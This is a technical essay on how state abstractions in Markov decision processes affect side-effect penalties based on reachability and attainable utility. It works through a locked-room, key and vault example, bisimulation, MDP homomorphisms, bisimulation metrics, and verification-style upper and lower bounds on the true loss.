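The optimistic model goes wrong by joining the end of one real path to the start of another. In the real environment, the agent can leave without the key and end up in $c_2$, and it can go from $c_1$ into the vault. Merging $c_1$ and $c_2$ connects these paths, so the model contains a route on which the agent leaves the key on its hook and then opens the vault. I'll call this a false route, meaning that each step is possible from some state in its starting cell, but the agent can't take all the steps in order.

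*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) gives a numerical example of this. A program tries to receive up to a hundred packets over a connection that breaks with probability 0.01 at each packet. If the connection breaks before any packet has arrived, the program either fails or starts again, and its environment decides which. If at least one packet has arrived, the program exits normally. The highest possible probability of failure is therefore 0.01. When the paper's method merges the packet counts into ranges, the upper bound on that probability rises to 1. The merged model no longer holds an exact count, so in it the program can keep receiving packets until the connection breaks, as it eventually must, and then fail as though no packet had arrived. Delaying the merging until after the second pass through the loop brings the bound back to 0.01.

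They compute these bounds with a game between two players. One makes the choices that the real system leaves open, and the other decides which member of a merged cell the system is in. If the players cooperate, they can exploit the false routes, which gives the upper bound. If they compete, the second player blocks whatever routes it can, which gives the lower bound. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that the two kinds of choice have to stay separate because mixing them gives very loose bounds. In the locked room, the agent chooses between $c_1$ and $c_2$ only once, at the door, but the optimistic model lets it choose again in the corridor, after the door has shut.

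The game can also keep a way out that the pessimistic model lacks. In the two-storeroom example, neither "go left" nor "go right" works in both rooms, so the pessimistic model has no way out. In Schmidt and colleagues' game, the opponent picks a storeroom before the agent picks its move, so the agent can get out of either one, assuming it can see which storeroom it is in.

Verifiers catch false routes by checking them against the detailed model. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) presents a method that does this for probabilistic systems, splitting abstract states when a reported violation turns out to be spurious. The method starts from a reported violation, but a hidden loss gives a score of 0, so there is no violation to check. To find one, a designer would have to check the routes to the options that the score counts as kept.

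Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid all false routes by searching with real steps. Their program moves through fine states but records only which cells it has visited, and it turns back when it enters a cell for the second time. It can still miss real routes. If it first enters the corridor without the key, it turns back when it later arrives with the key, because it has already visited $c_1$, and it never reaches the vault. It does find the vault if it first enters with the key. A separate check uses a theorem prover to test whether each step works from every member of the cell. The check fails in the corridor, so the method adds "has the key" to the list of distinctions and starts over.

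The same fault shows up in abstractions of actions. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) describes when a high-level action theory is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. With a sound abstraction, a planner can fill in the details of each high-level step independently and be certain the whole plan works. The plan "leave the room, then enter the vault" lacks this guarantee, because a planner that fills in "leave" with the quicker exit can't complete it.

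### A permanent fact becomes a repeated chance

The averaged model also has a false route, but one that succeeds only with some probability. The result is so bad because the agent can retry. In the five-state example from Vereecken and colleagues, the merged state led straight to a dead end, so the agent had only one chance. In the corridor, a failed attempt leaves the agent in the cell it started from, and in the model each new attempt has an independent 1/2 chance of success. In reality, the second attempt goes exactly like the first, because the agent either has the key or doesn't.

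Changing the weights doesn't help much. If $c_1$ has weight $w$, the reachability of the vault from the corridor is $\gamma w/(1-\gamma(1-w))$, which at $\gamma = 1$ is 1 for any positive $w$. With $w = 0.01$, the agent in the model needs a hundred attempts on average but eventually gets in. Discounting lowers the reachability to about 0.08 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but that is far too low for an agent that has the key.

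Merging states can make a permanent failure look temporary. Schmidt and colleagues use the running example of an electric taxi that moves to the next square with probability 0.9 and gets stuck in traffic with probability 0.1, in which case it can try again. Its battery has six levels, and at level 0 it can never move again. Suppose someone merges all six levels with equal weights. Away from the charging station, each move then succeeds with probability $(5 \times 0.9 + 0)/6 = 0.75$, so in the merged model a taxi with a flat battery can reach any square by trying often enough. Schmidt and colleagues never merge target states with other states, which rules out this merger when the target is a flat battery. Their rule wouldn't prevent the merger if the target were a square on the map.

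They also prove by example that an averaged model can underestimate or overestimate reachability. In the example, the highest probability of reaching the target is 0.6. Merging two of the states lowers this to 0.5. Merging a third state into the same cell raises it to 1, because the agent can now repeat one action forever. The true reachability always lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values.

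The underlying problem is that the merged process is no longer Markov, so what happens next depends on how the agent reached the merged state. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a four-state example to show that remembering one extra step doesn't always fix this. If the agent repeats an action that keeps it in the merged state $N$ times, only the step before those repeats identifies which original state it is in. Likewise, an agent that has waited in the corridor for an hour still needs to know how it left the room.

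Accurate weights would therefore have to be a belief about the fine state, based on the agent's full history. An agent that remembers taking the key would put all the weight on $c_1$ and its scores would be right, but remembering that is the same as keeping $c_1$ and $c_2$ apart.

It is more usual to set the weights by how often the agent visits each fine state, which Allen and colleagues call a natural choice. For a reachability penalty, this means that the more reliably the agent takes the key, the less the averaged model reflects the times it doesn't. If the agent takes the key 99 times out of 100, the model gives the vault a reachability of 0.899 from the corridor every time. That is almost exactly right for those 99 times, but the true value is 0 for the other one.

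Averaged models can still be useful for planning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such a model can support finding good policies even though it will be wrong. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, policies from averaged models were often close to optimal, though some were arbitrarily bad, and the game-based models did best overall. But Schmidt and colleagues built their cells around one known property after analyzing the whole detailed model, whereas a designer who merged $c_1$ and $c_2$ did so without considering the vault.

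### Too few skills

A model can lose routes by merging actions, without merging any states. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013) divides the state space into regions, such as the rooms of a building. A macro-action is a fixed policy that the agent follows inside one region until it leaves. The abstract model keeps only the states on the borders between regions and lets the agent choose only among macro-actions.

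The model discounts each macro-action by the time it takes, so the routes that remain have the right length. If crossing a room takes five certain steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the crossing is discounted by $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, just as it would be step by step. But as Hauskrecht and colleagues say, some behaviors can't be realized in the model. They are concerned with how much reward is lost as a result, but a reachability score is also affected if the missing behavior is the way back.

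Suppose a robot that fetches things from the vault has skills for leaving the room with or without the key and for opening the vault, but none for unlocking the room again, because its job never requires that. With $c_1$ and $c_2$ kept separate and $\gamma = 1$, leaving with the key now scores 1/3 because the model contains no skill for getting back to the room, although a robot that could use its basic movements would turn the key. If the robot has no skill for opening the vault either, both exits score 1/3, as in the pessimistic model, because the vault is also out of reach from the baseline and its loss no longer counts.

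Removing skills can never raise reachability. If it lowers reachability from the current state, the penalty counts losses that didn't happen, and if it lowers reachability from the baseline, real losses go uncounted. States in the interior of a region also drop out of the model, so they can't be targets unless the designer redraws the regions.

Hauskrecht and colleagues suggest an obvious fix: keep the basic actions alongside the macro-actions. The best policy and every route then remain available, but the model has as many states as before and more actions, so most of the computational savings are lost. They also give conditions under which a set of macro-actions allows a near-optimal policy, but those conditions concern the reward of one problem. Relative reachability in effect has a separate reward for every target, and macro-actions that suit one target may be no use for another.

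Planning better with the same skills won't recover a missing way back. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) guarantees that no better plan exists among the refinements of the top-level operator that planning starts from, so the guarantee doesn't cover a way back outside those refinements.

### A route that exists but that someone can't use

So far the agent has always known whether it had the key. Suppose instead that someone in the corridor has a key but doesn't know whether it opens the vault. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) distinguishes an optimistic plan, which reaches the goal in at least one possible course of events, from a secure plan, which reaches it from every possible starting state whatever happens. "Walk to the vault and try the key" is optimistic but not secure. Her ignorance does not matter here, though, because trying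 the key is the right thing to do if it fits and does no harm if it doesn't.

Not knowing which of the two states you are in matters when they require different actions and a mistake is permanent. Suppose the vault has two keyholes, the key fits the left one in $c_1$ and the right one in $c_2$, and trying the wrong one jams the lock permanently. With $\gamma = 1$, someone who knows which state she is in can reach the vault with certainty. Someone who can't tell, and for whom the two are equally likely, has a chance of 1/2 and no secure plan.

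The optimistic model gives 1 here and the pessimistic model gives 0, because no single action works in both states. The averaged model with equal weights gives 1/2, which is right for the person who can't tell which state they are in. It was wrong about the locked room because it allowed endless retries, which the jammed lock prevents here. If the opponent picks the state first, the game gives 1 even in the worst case, because the agent sees the opponent's choice before it acts.

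Which reachability figure a penalty should use depends on whose options it is meant to protect. A robot that remembers how it came into the corridor knows which keyhole to use, but a person who arrives later may not. If the keys had labels and the robot threw the labels away while tidying, the person's chance of opening the vault would fall from 1 to 1/2. The robot's reachability would stay the same, so a penalty based on it would be zero.

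## Which abstractions leave the scores exact?

The corridor model went wrong because one cell held two states that respond differently to the same action. Trying the vault door opens it for an agent with the key and does nothing for an agent without it. If no cell contains such a pair, the merging is a bisimulation, and reachability in the abstract model can be exact.

### Bisimulation

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, restate the definition that Givan, Dean and Greig gave in 2003. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same cell, every action $a$ and every cell $c$,

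$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid s_2,a).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is a reward, not a reachability. The second equation compares only the total probability of landing in each cell, so the two states can lead to different fine states within the same cell.

The reward in the first equation is normally the task reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot washing dishes. Changing the kitchen wallpaper doesn't affect the task, so a bisimulation can leave the wallpaper out. This is the wrong result for someone worried about side effects, because a robot that strips the wallpaper has caused one.

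Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use a version without the reward. They call a partition of the states homogeneous if, for each action, states in the same cell have the same probability of moving to each cell. Below, "bisimulation" is used in this sense, and the targets separately represent what people care about.

Under a bisimulation, unlike in the corridor, an agent can do the same things from every state in a merged cell. The optimistic, pessimistic and averaged models therefore coincide, whatever weights the averaged model uses.

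### Why the reachabilities come out right

Suppose the merging is a bisimulation and the target $T$ is a union of cells, so each cell lies entirely inside or outside it. Then the reachability of $T$ from any fine state $x$ equals its reachability from the cell $\phi(x)$ in the abstract model.

The proof follows value iteration, the usual way to compute these numbers. It starts with $R_0(x;T)$, which is 1 if $x$ is in $T$ and 0 otherwise, and then applies the recursion repeatedly. States in $T$ keep the value 1, and for all others

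$$R_{k+1}(x;T) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R_k(z;T).$$

$R_k$ is the best discounted chance of arriving within $k$ steps, and it rises toward $R$ as $k$ grows. $R^\phi_k$ is the same quantity in the abstract model.

At $k=0$ the two models agree, because all members of a cell are in $T$ or none are. Suppose they agree at step $k$. For any $x$ outside $T$ and any action $a$, grouping the next states by cell gives

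$$\sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R_k(z;T) = \sum_{c} R^\phi_k(c;T) \sum_{z \in c} p(z \mid x,a) = \sum_{c} p_\phi(c \mid \phi(x),a)\, R^\phi_k(c;T).$$

The first step uses the agreement at $k$, and the second uses the bisimulation. Each action therefore has the same value in both models, so the best action's value is also the same, and the values agree at step $k+1$. Since they agree at every step, they agree in the limit.

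Starting value iteration from 0 matters when $\gamma = 1$. In a dead end the recursion reduces to $R = R$, which any number satisfies, so value iteration keeps the starting value there, and the correct value is 0.

The proof also shows that an agent that sees only the cells can still act optimally, because the best action for a cell in the abstract model is a best action for every state in that cell.

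Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a merging is a bisimulation, in the sense that includes the reward, exactly when the value-iteration update turns every function that is constant on cells into another such function. One direction is the induction step above. For the other, suppose two members of a cell have different chances of moving to some cell $c$. Updating the function that equals 1 on $c$ and 0 elsewhere then gives the two states different values, so the result is not constant on their cell.

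The same argument applies to attainable utility, but the auxiliary reward $r$ must also be the same for all members of a cell. This is because the update becomes $V_{k+1}(x) = \max_a \left[r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_z p(z \mid x,a) V_k(z)\right]$, starting from 0 and with $\gamma < 1$. A reward for an intact vase meets this requirement in a model that tracks only the vase, but not in the position-only model.

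### Exact reachabilities, wrong average

Relative reachability is an average, and it can be inexact even when every term in it is exact. In the toy vase room, merging the two broken-vase states is a bisimulation, because every action taken after the accident leaves the vase broken. The reachability of each remaining cell is therefore exact, but this merge raised the score from 1/2 to 2/3.

Giving the merged cell the weight of both its members, 2/4, brings the score back to 1/2. But this repair worked because the robot could still reach both broken-vase states after the accident. In the vase-and-lamp room with nine shard patterns, where the robot can choose a pattern but can't rearrange the shards afterward, the score without merging was 18/20. Merging the patterns is a bisimulation, but if each merged cell gets the combined weight of its nine members, the score falls to 2/20 because only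 the two intact-vase states count as lost. The robot can no longer reach sixteen combinations of pattern and lamp setting that it could once have chosen, but the merged score doesn't count them as lost because the robot can still reach "broken" with either lamp setting.

To be exact, then, a designer has to settle the targets before merging anything. Three conditions together are enough:

1. The merging is a bisimulation. Merging $c_1$ with $c_2$ in the corridor violates this.
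2. Every target is a union of cells or, for attainable utility, every auxiliary reward is constant on cells. The position-only model of the vase room violates this, although it is a bisimulation.
3. The targets and their weights come from the fine model and stay the same after merging. Counting the targets again after merging is what turned 1/2 into 2/3.

When all three hold, every term of the sum is the same in both models, whatever the current state and the baseline are. The abstract model also correctly predicts which cell the world would be in if the agent did nothing, so its baseline is correct.

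Relative reachability in its original form makes every fine state a target, so these conditions require each single state to be a union of cells. That is possible only if each cell has one member, which means no states can be merged. To gain anything from an exact abstraction, a designer has to accept sets of states as targets, as Krakovna proposed for other reasons.

### When people are indifferent between two states

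Krakovna advised using the coarsest representation that never merges two states with different human reward. The corridor shows what can go wrong if the designer also uses that representation as the world model.

Suppose people care only about whether the agent has reached the vault. The room $u$ and the corridor states $c_1$ and $c_2$ all have the same reward, so the coarsest consistent merging has two cells, "in the vault" and "not in the vault". Let these be the two targets, with equal weights and $\gamma = 1$. In the fine model, leaving the room without the key makes the vault unreachable and scores 1/2. In the merged model, the agent stays in the same cell when it leaves, and the baseline is in that cell too, so the score is 0 no matter what the model allows an agent in that cell to do. This is a hidden loss of access to the vault, the only thing people care about in this example.

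The rule compares only the reward of the states themselves, not their value, meaning the reward people can expect from now on. It therefore ignores that people may want the key to open the vault later. Comparing states by value instead would change which states are merged and lead to problems discussed below.

The better remedy is to split the cells until they form a bisimulation. Dean and Givan's algorithm takes any partition and finds its coarsest homogeneous refinement, which is the bisimulation with the fewest cells that still separates all the states the original partition separated.

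- Trying the vault door moves an agent in $c_1$ into the vault and does nothing from $u$ or $c_2$, so $c_1$ gets its own cell.
- Taking the key and leaving moves an agent from $u$ into $c_1$'s cell, and is impossible from $c_2$, so $u$ and $c_2$ separate.
- No further splits are necessary, and the result has four cells.

This leaves four cells for four states, so it saves nothing here. If the fine model also includes a lamp that the agent can switch anywhere, there are eight states, but the algorithm still stops at four cells because the lamp never changes what any other action does. The algorithm removes the lamp and keeps the key without anyone having to specify that the key is important.

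The targets should still be the original two. The new cells let the model predict correctly but get no weight in the average. Leaving without the key then scores 1/2 and leaving with it scores 0, as in the fine model. Krakovna's rule is a reasonable way to choose targets, but the world model may need distinctions that the targets don't.

### Abstractions built for one task

Most research on state abstraction examines which states can be merged while preserving good behavior on a given task. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts these abstractions into five types, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes. The table lists them from finest to coarsest, and each row allows every merge that the rows above it allow.

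| Type | What members of a cell share | Auxiliary values, if the auxiliary reward is constant on cells |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Task reward and chance of moving to each cell, for each action | Exact |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Task value of each action, under every policy | Can be wrong |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Task value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterward | Can be wrong |
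| $a^*$-irrelevance | Best action and its task value | Can be wrong |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | Best action | Can be wrong |

Walsh and colleagues report that planning in the merged model gives an optimal policy for the real task with the first four types, but not always with $\pi^*$-irrelevance. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a value loss of zero for $\pi^*$-irrelevance. The two statements are compatible because there is always an optimal policy that treats all states in a cell alike, but planning in the merged model may not find it.

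Model-irrelevance is bisimulation with the task reward included, so the induction proof covers its auxiliary values. The guarantee fails for the next row, $Q^\pi$-irrelevance. Suppose a robot can send an order with one of two couriers. The first delivers either the whole order or nothing, with equal chances, and the second always delivers half. The task reward is proportional to the amount delivered. Nothing the robot does after handing over the order affects the result, so "sent with the first" and "sent with the second" have the same task value under every policy, and $Q^\pi$-irrelevance allows merging them. Now let "the whole order arrived" be a target, with $\gamma = 1$. Its reachability is 1/2 before the robot chooses a courier and 0 after it chooses the second. In the merged model both couriers lead to the same cell, so the target is as reachable after the choice as before, and the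 loss is 0. The coarser types also allow this merging, so the guarantee fails for them too.

That problem concerns auxiliary rewards that are constant on the cells. The problem is worse for an auxiliary reward that depends on something the merging has removed, and even the strictest type of abstraction doesn't guarantee that the model can represent such a reward. If the task gives a reward of 1 for being on the right of the vase room, the position-only model satisfies model-irrelevance, because the vase affects neither this reward nor the robot's movements. The model therefore satisfies all five types, although it can't represent a reward for an intact vase.

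Whether a coarser type keeps an object can depend on irrelevant facts about the task. Walsh and colleagues use a grid world with four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a Color and a Counter. One action raises the Color and gives a larger negative reward the higher the Color already is. Another raises the Counter and gives a fixed negative reward. The optimal policy never takes either action.

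$Q^*$-irrelevance kept X, Y and Color, $a^*$-irrelevance kept only X and Y, and $\pi^*$-irrelevance kept only X. Color survives under $Q^*$-irrelevance because Color changes the value of an action that the agent would never choose. All three drop Counter, and by the rules of the game model-irrelevance would drop it too. If Color and Counter stood for the condition of two vases, a penalty computed in the $Q^*$ model could count damage to the Color vase but not the Counter vase, regardless of which vase people value.

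A designer could instead apply the $Q^*$ rule to the penalty's own rewards, giving each target a reward for reaching it and merging two states only if every action has the same optimal value in both states for every target. With $\gamma < 1$, the reachabilities in the merged model are then exact. The merging can also be coarser than a bisimulation, since two states that reach all the listed targets equally well can share a cell even if they do so by different routes. But finding this merging requires the fine reachabilities, which the abstraction was supposed to make easier to compute. Walsh and colleagues call the effort of discovering $Q^*$ and $a^*$ abstractions "admittedly daunting", and justify it by reusing the result on many related problems. The same justification could apply to a penalty used in many similar rooms, provided none of them contains an important object that the first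 rooms lacked.

### Renaming the actions

Bisimulation compares actions by name, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. The two storerooms can't share a cell in a bisimulation because "go left" leads out of only one of them, even though the rooms differ only in the name of the action that leads out.

An MDP homomorphism can merge states even when their matching actions have different names. It translates the actions in each fine state into abstract actions, and the transition probabilities must match after the translation. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) develops a theory of abstraction around such maps. In the storerooms, "left" in one room and "right" in the other both translate to "toward the exit", and the corridor's reachability from the merged cell is 0.9, which is correct for both rooms. The induction proof still works because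 renaming actions doesn't change the value of the best one.

The translation matters more for the penalty of Turner and colleagues, which compares individual actions. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for the first arrival in the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the room with its exit on the left, going left is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.81, so going left has a penalty of 0.09 before scaling. In the other room, going left has the same effect as waiting, so it has no penalty. A merged model that kept the names "left" and "right" would have to assign going left the same penalty in both rooms.

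An agent can carry out the translation only if it can tell which room it is in. Otherwise it must again choose at random, which gives a reachability of about 0.82.

Homomorphisms also make it easy to merge things that look interchangeable, such as two vases on the same shelf, by translating "break vase 1" into "break a vase". This leaves the scores exact only if no target depends on which vase is which, so it fails if one of them is an heirloom with its own target.

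### When no two states are exactly alike

Bisimulation requires probabilities to be equal, and real ones rarely are. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, call exact partitioning impractical in continuous state spaces because infinitesimal changes in the reward or the dynamics can change the result. Abel and colleagues similarly note that exact abstractions have nothing to merge in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

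Suppose ten vases stand in a row, and the robot can break the first intact one or try to glue the first broken one. There are $2^{10} = 1024$ states. If every attempt at gluing works with probability 0.8, and the targets depend only on how many vases are intact, then the model only has to track the number of broken vases, which gives 11 cells. If the probabilities differ by even a ten-thousandth from vase to vase, all 1024 states stay separate, although the reachabilities would hardly change. Two states that differ in their first broken vase now have different chances of a successful repair, and the split spreads to every state that leads to them.

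Distance has a similar effect. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chain of positions with a reward at one of them. Optimal action values depend on the distance to the reward, so even clustering by $Q^*$, which is coarser than bisimulation, can merge almost nothing. Similarly, in a hundred-square hallway with a target at the end, each square has a different reachability when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 1$, every square has reachability 1, but a bisimulation still separates them because only the last one leads directly to the end.

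One response is to merge states that differ only slightly, and the numerical bounds on nearly exact merging limit the error this can cause. Finding the best such merging is also harder than finding the best exact one. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give an efficient test of whether two models are exactly equivalent. But they show that finding the smallest model that is equivalent up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They offer an approximation algorithm instead.

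### Softer abstractions

Much recent work measures how far apart two states are instead of testing whether they match. A side-effect penalty averages over many targets, so the important property of such a measure is how many rewards it covers.

The standard one covers a single reward. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives it as

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

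$W_1$ is the average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability has to move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. If $R$ is the reward for crossing the vase room, the distance between the intact and broken states is 0, so any method that merges nearby states will merge these first. If $R$ is instead 1 per step while the vase is intact and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $d = 1 + 0.9d$, so the distance is 10, the same as the loss in attainable utility.

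Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, builds on such distances. He maps states and actions to abstract ones probabilistically, with MDP homomorphisms as a special case. His main theorem bounds the error in the optimal value by the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, and his method refines the abstraction once the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. On small benchmark problems, the method performed near-optimally under substantial compression.

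The bound concerns the value of one reward. With the room-crossing reward, the position-only abstraction has an abstraction error of 0, so the method would never split states according to the vase. A designer could replace the reward difference in the distance with the largest difference over all the auxiliary rewards. That distance is at least as large as the one for each reward, so the theorem should hold for each of them. Adding more rewards would reduce the compression, and Rosas doesn't test this.

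Learned versions also tend to depend on a single reward. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains a compressed state to contain all the information needed to predict the current reward, and to be as informative as the agent's full history for predicting the next compressed state. Only the first objective involves predicting anything outside the compressed state, so if the reward ignores the vase, a state that records just the robot's position satisfies both. Using histories helps when the agent can't see whether it is carrying the key, because its history may still record picking up the key. Whether the compressed state keeps that record depends on whether the key ever affects the reward.

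*Smaller Abstract State Spaces* gets much smaller models by weighting mismatches by how often one policy visits each state. The paper acknowledges that this ties the abstraction to that policy, and notes a case where the weights miss the positions that matter, so that collapsing the whole task into a single state counts as a valid reduction. This is a problem for a side-effect penalty. If the policy never breaks the vase, the broken states have no weight, so the abstraction can put them in the same cells as the intact ones. The penalty would then not register the loss when another policy does break the vase.

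*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proposes another condition, for hierarchical reinforcement learning, that is strictly weaker than bisimulation. One of its examples satisfies the condition while merging two states that no homomorphism could merge. The condition is meant to give near-optimal behavior, but a policy is near-optimal only for a particular reward. A designer would therefore need to check the condition again for every target, and for the baseline as well as the current state.

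Vereecken and colleagues merge states according to predictions of "outcomes", features of the environment that matter for rewards but don't belong to any one task. This is close to what a list of targets requires. Their proof of optimal transfer between tasks applies only to problems they call plannable, in which a fixed sequence of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to what happens. Many repairs aren't plannable. A robot mending a vase has to check whether the last piece held before deciding what to do next, so the proof wouldn't cover the reachability of the mended vase.

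The causal states of Zhang and colleagues are stricter. Two histories share a causal state only if they give the same probabilities for everything the agent will observe and do from then on. This rule ignores reward, so it separates histories that lead to visibly different futures even if the difference doesn't affect reward. A dishwashing robot that could see the wallpaper and the weather outside would have to keep track of both.

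## What can be proved when the abstraction is not exact?

When computing a bisimulation is impractical, a designer has to accept cells that group states with different behavior, so no abstract score is right for every state in such a cell. The designer can still seek a guarantee that the true loss never exceeds a number computed from the abstract model. Software verifiers routinely get guarantees from inexact abstractions, but their usual method doesn't work for reachability penalties.

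That method, checking that no path in an optimistic model ends in a bad state, works because the claim is about all paths.

### Always, possibly

An agent has kept an option open if, from every state it can reach, some path still leads to the target $T$. In computation tree logic (CTL), which verifiers use to describe branching futures, this condition is $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,T$. $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path", $\mathbf{G}$ "at every point", $\mathbf{E}$ "on some path" and $\mathbf{F}$ "at some point", so the formula reads "always, possibly $T$".

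An optimistic model is safe for the "always" part because it includes every place the agent could reach, but it is unsafe for the "possibly" part because a route it contains may not exist. A pessimistic model contains only real routes, but it leaves out some of the places the agent can reach, and the option may disappear in one of those. A proof of "always, possibly" therefore needs both models.

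Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, give an example that closely resembles a side effect. A small controller extends and retracts an aircraft's landing gear according to a lever. If the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "retract". It then enters a group of states in which moving the lever cannot extend the gear until someone turns the controller off and on again. Ordinary flights never trigger the fault, but it violates the $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}$ property that the controller can get from every reachable state to one with the gear extended. The example is based on a bug they found in a real machine-code program.

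Counterexample-guided refinement, which splits cells to remove false routes, can't check this property. It works from a single path that violates the property, but proving that the gear is stuck also requires showing that no path leads out of the state where that path ends.

$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}$ only approximates what a penalty measures. It gives a yes or a no, so a vase that the robot can glue with probability 0.8 counts as fully recoverable. It has no baseline, so it fails for the sandwich that a person was going to eat anyway. In its plain form, "always" covers everything the agent could do. To check one particular policy, a verifier has to restrict "always" to the states that policy can visit, while "possibly" still ranges over every available action.

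### A bound that uses both models

Suppose that for each target $T$ the designer has two numbers that enclose the true reachability:

$$\underline R(x;T) \;\le\; R(x;T) \;\le\; \overline R(x;T).$$

With current state $s$ and baseline $s'$, the loss for $T$ is $\max(R(s';T)-R(s;T),\,0)$. Raising the first term or lowering the second can only make this larger, so

$$\text{loss}_T \;\le\; \max\big(\overline R(s';T)-\underline R(s;T),\;0\big).$$

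Swapping the roles of $\overline R$ and $\underline R$ gives the lower half of the two-sided bound, $\max(\underline R(s';T)-\overline R(s;T),\,0)$. Both inequalities still hold for a weighted average over targets, provided that the targets and weights come from the fine model and every target is a union of cells.

In the locked room, the optimistic model gives the upper numbers and the pessimistic model gives the lower ones. With $\gamma=1$ and the corridor as a single cell, the bound for an agent that has left the room is as follows.

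| Target | Highest possible, from the room | Lowest possible, from the corridor | Bound on the loss | True loss, with the key | True loss, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The upper bound of 2/3 is exact for an agent that left the key behind. For an agent that took the key, the true score is 0, so the bound overstates the loss by 2/3. The lower bound is 0 for both agents. Since 0 and 2/3 are both true scores, no narrower interval for a single corridor cell could cover both agents.

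If the penalty uses the upper bound, the agent can no longer abandon the vault without being penalized. But the bound is 2/3 whether the agent leaves with or without the key, so it still has no reason to pick up the key, and if $\lambda$ is large it won't leave the room at all. Splitting the corridor cell lowers the bound to 0 with the key and leaves it at 2/3 without it.

The bound can also penalize an agent for doing nothing. If the agent stays in the room, the highest possible reachability of the vault is 1 and the lowest is 0, because the pessimistic model has no route through the corridor. The bound on the score is then 1/3, even though the current state is the baseline state. The errors in the two terms add up instead of canceling because the bound deliberately uses the highest value for one term and the lowest for the other.

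One repair uses the fact that an agent that can get back to the baseline can do from there whatever the baseline could do. Going to $s'$ and then on to $T$ is one way of reaching $T$, so $R(s;T) \ge R(s;s')\,R(s';T)$. Therefore

$$\text{loss}_T \;\le\; \overline R(s';T)\,\big(1-\underline R(s;s')\big).$$

The designer can use whichever of the two bounds is smaller. For an agent that waits, $R(s;s')$ is 1 and the new bound is 0. In the vase-and-lamp room with $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that has switched the lamp can switch it back in one step, so no target has lost more than 0.1, however crude the rest of the model is. This return test was a poor penalty in the Box gridworld, but it works better as a bound because the designer can use the other bound when return is impossible. It requires a proof that the agent can get back to the exact baseline state, since reaching another state in the same cell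 may not be enough.

The matching bound for absolute differences in attainable utility has to allow for gains as well as losses:

$$\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big| \;\le\; \max\big(\overline V_r(s')-\underline V_r(s),\;\; \overline V_r(s)-\underline V_r(s')\big).$$

Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step in the vault, with $\gamma=0.9$. The attainable utility is 10 in the vault, 9 in the corridor with the key, 8.1 in the room and 0 in the corridor without the key. The true difference from the baseline is 0.9 for leaving with the key and 8.1 for leaving without it. The pessimistic values are 0 in both the room and the corridor, so the bound is $\max(8.1-0,\;9-0)=9$ for either exit. The bound exceeds the true difference even for the agent without the key, because the abstraction doesn't rule out that leaving the room raised attainable utility from 0 to 9.

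Turner and colleagues also divide their penalty by the sum of the attainable utilities of doing nothing. A bound on the ratio has to divide by the lowest possible value of that sum. If the vault reward is the only one on the list, that value is 0 and there is no finite bound.

### Moves that must exist and moves that may

In a world without chance, and with $\gamma=1$, a single diagram can provide both the upper and lower numbers for the bounds. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced the idea behind this diagram, later called a modal transition system, for specifications in which a system must be capable of some transitions and is merely permitted others. Antonik, Huth and colleagues (2008) describe such a system as an under-approximation and an over-approximation of behavior within one specification. For an abstraction, the required transitions are the must moves and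 the permitted ones are the may moves.

On such a diagram, a statement can be true, false or unknown. Checking "always, possibly $T$" takes two passes:

1. Mark a cell "yes" if a chain of must moves leads from it to $T$, and "no" if not even a chain of may moves does. The remaining cells are unknown.
2. The whole statement is true if may moves from the start lead only to "yes" cells. It is false if a chain of must moves leads from the start to a "no" cell. Otherwise it is unknown.

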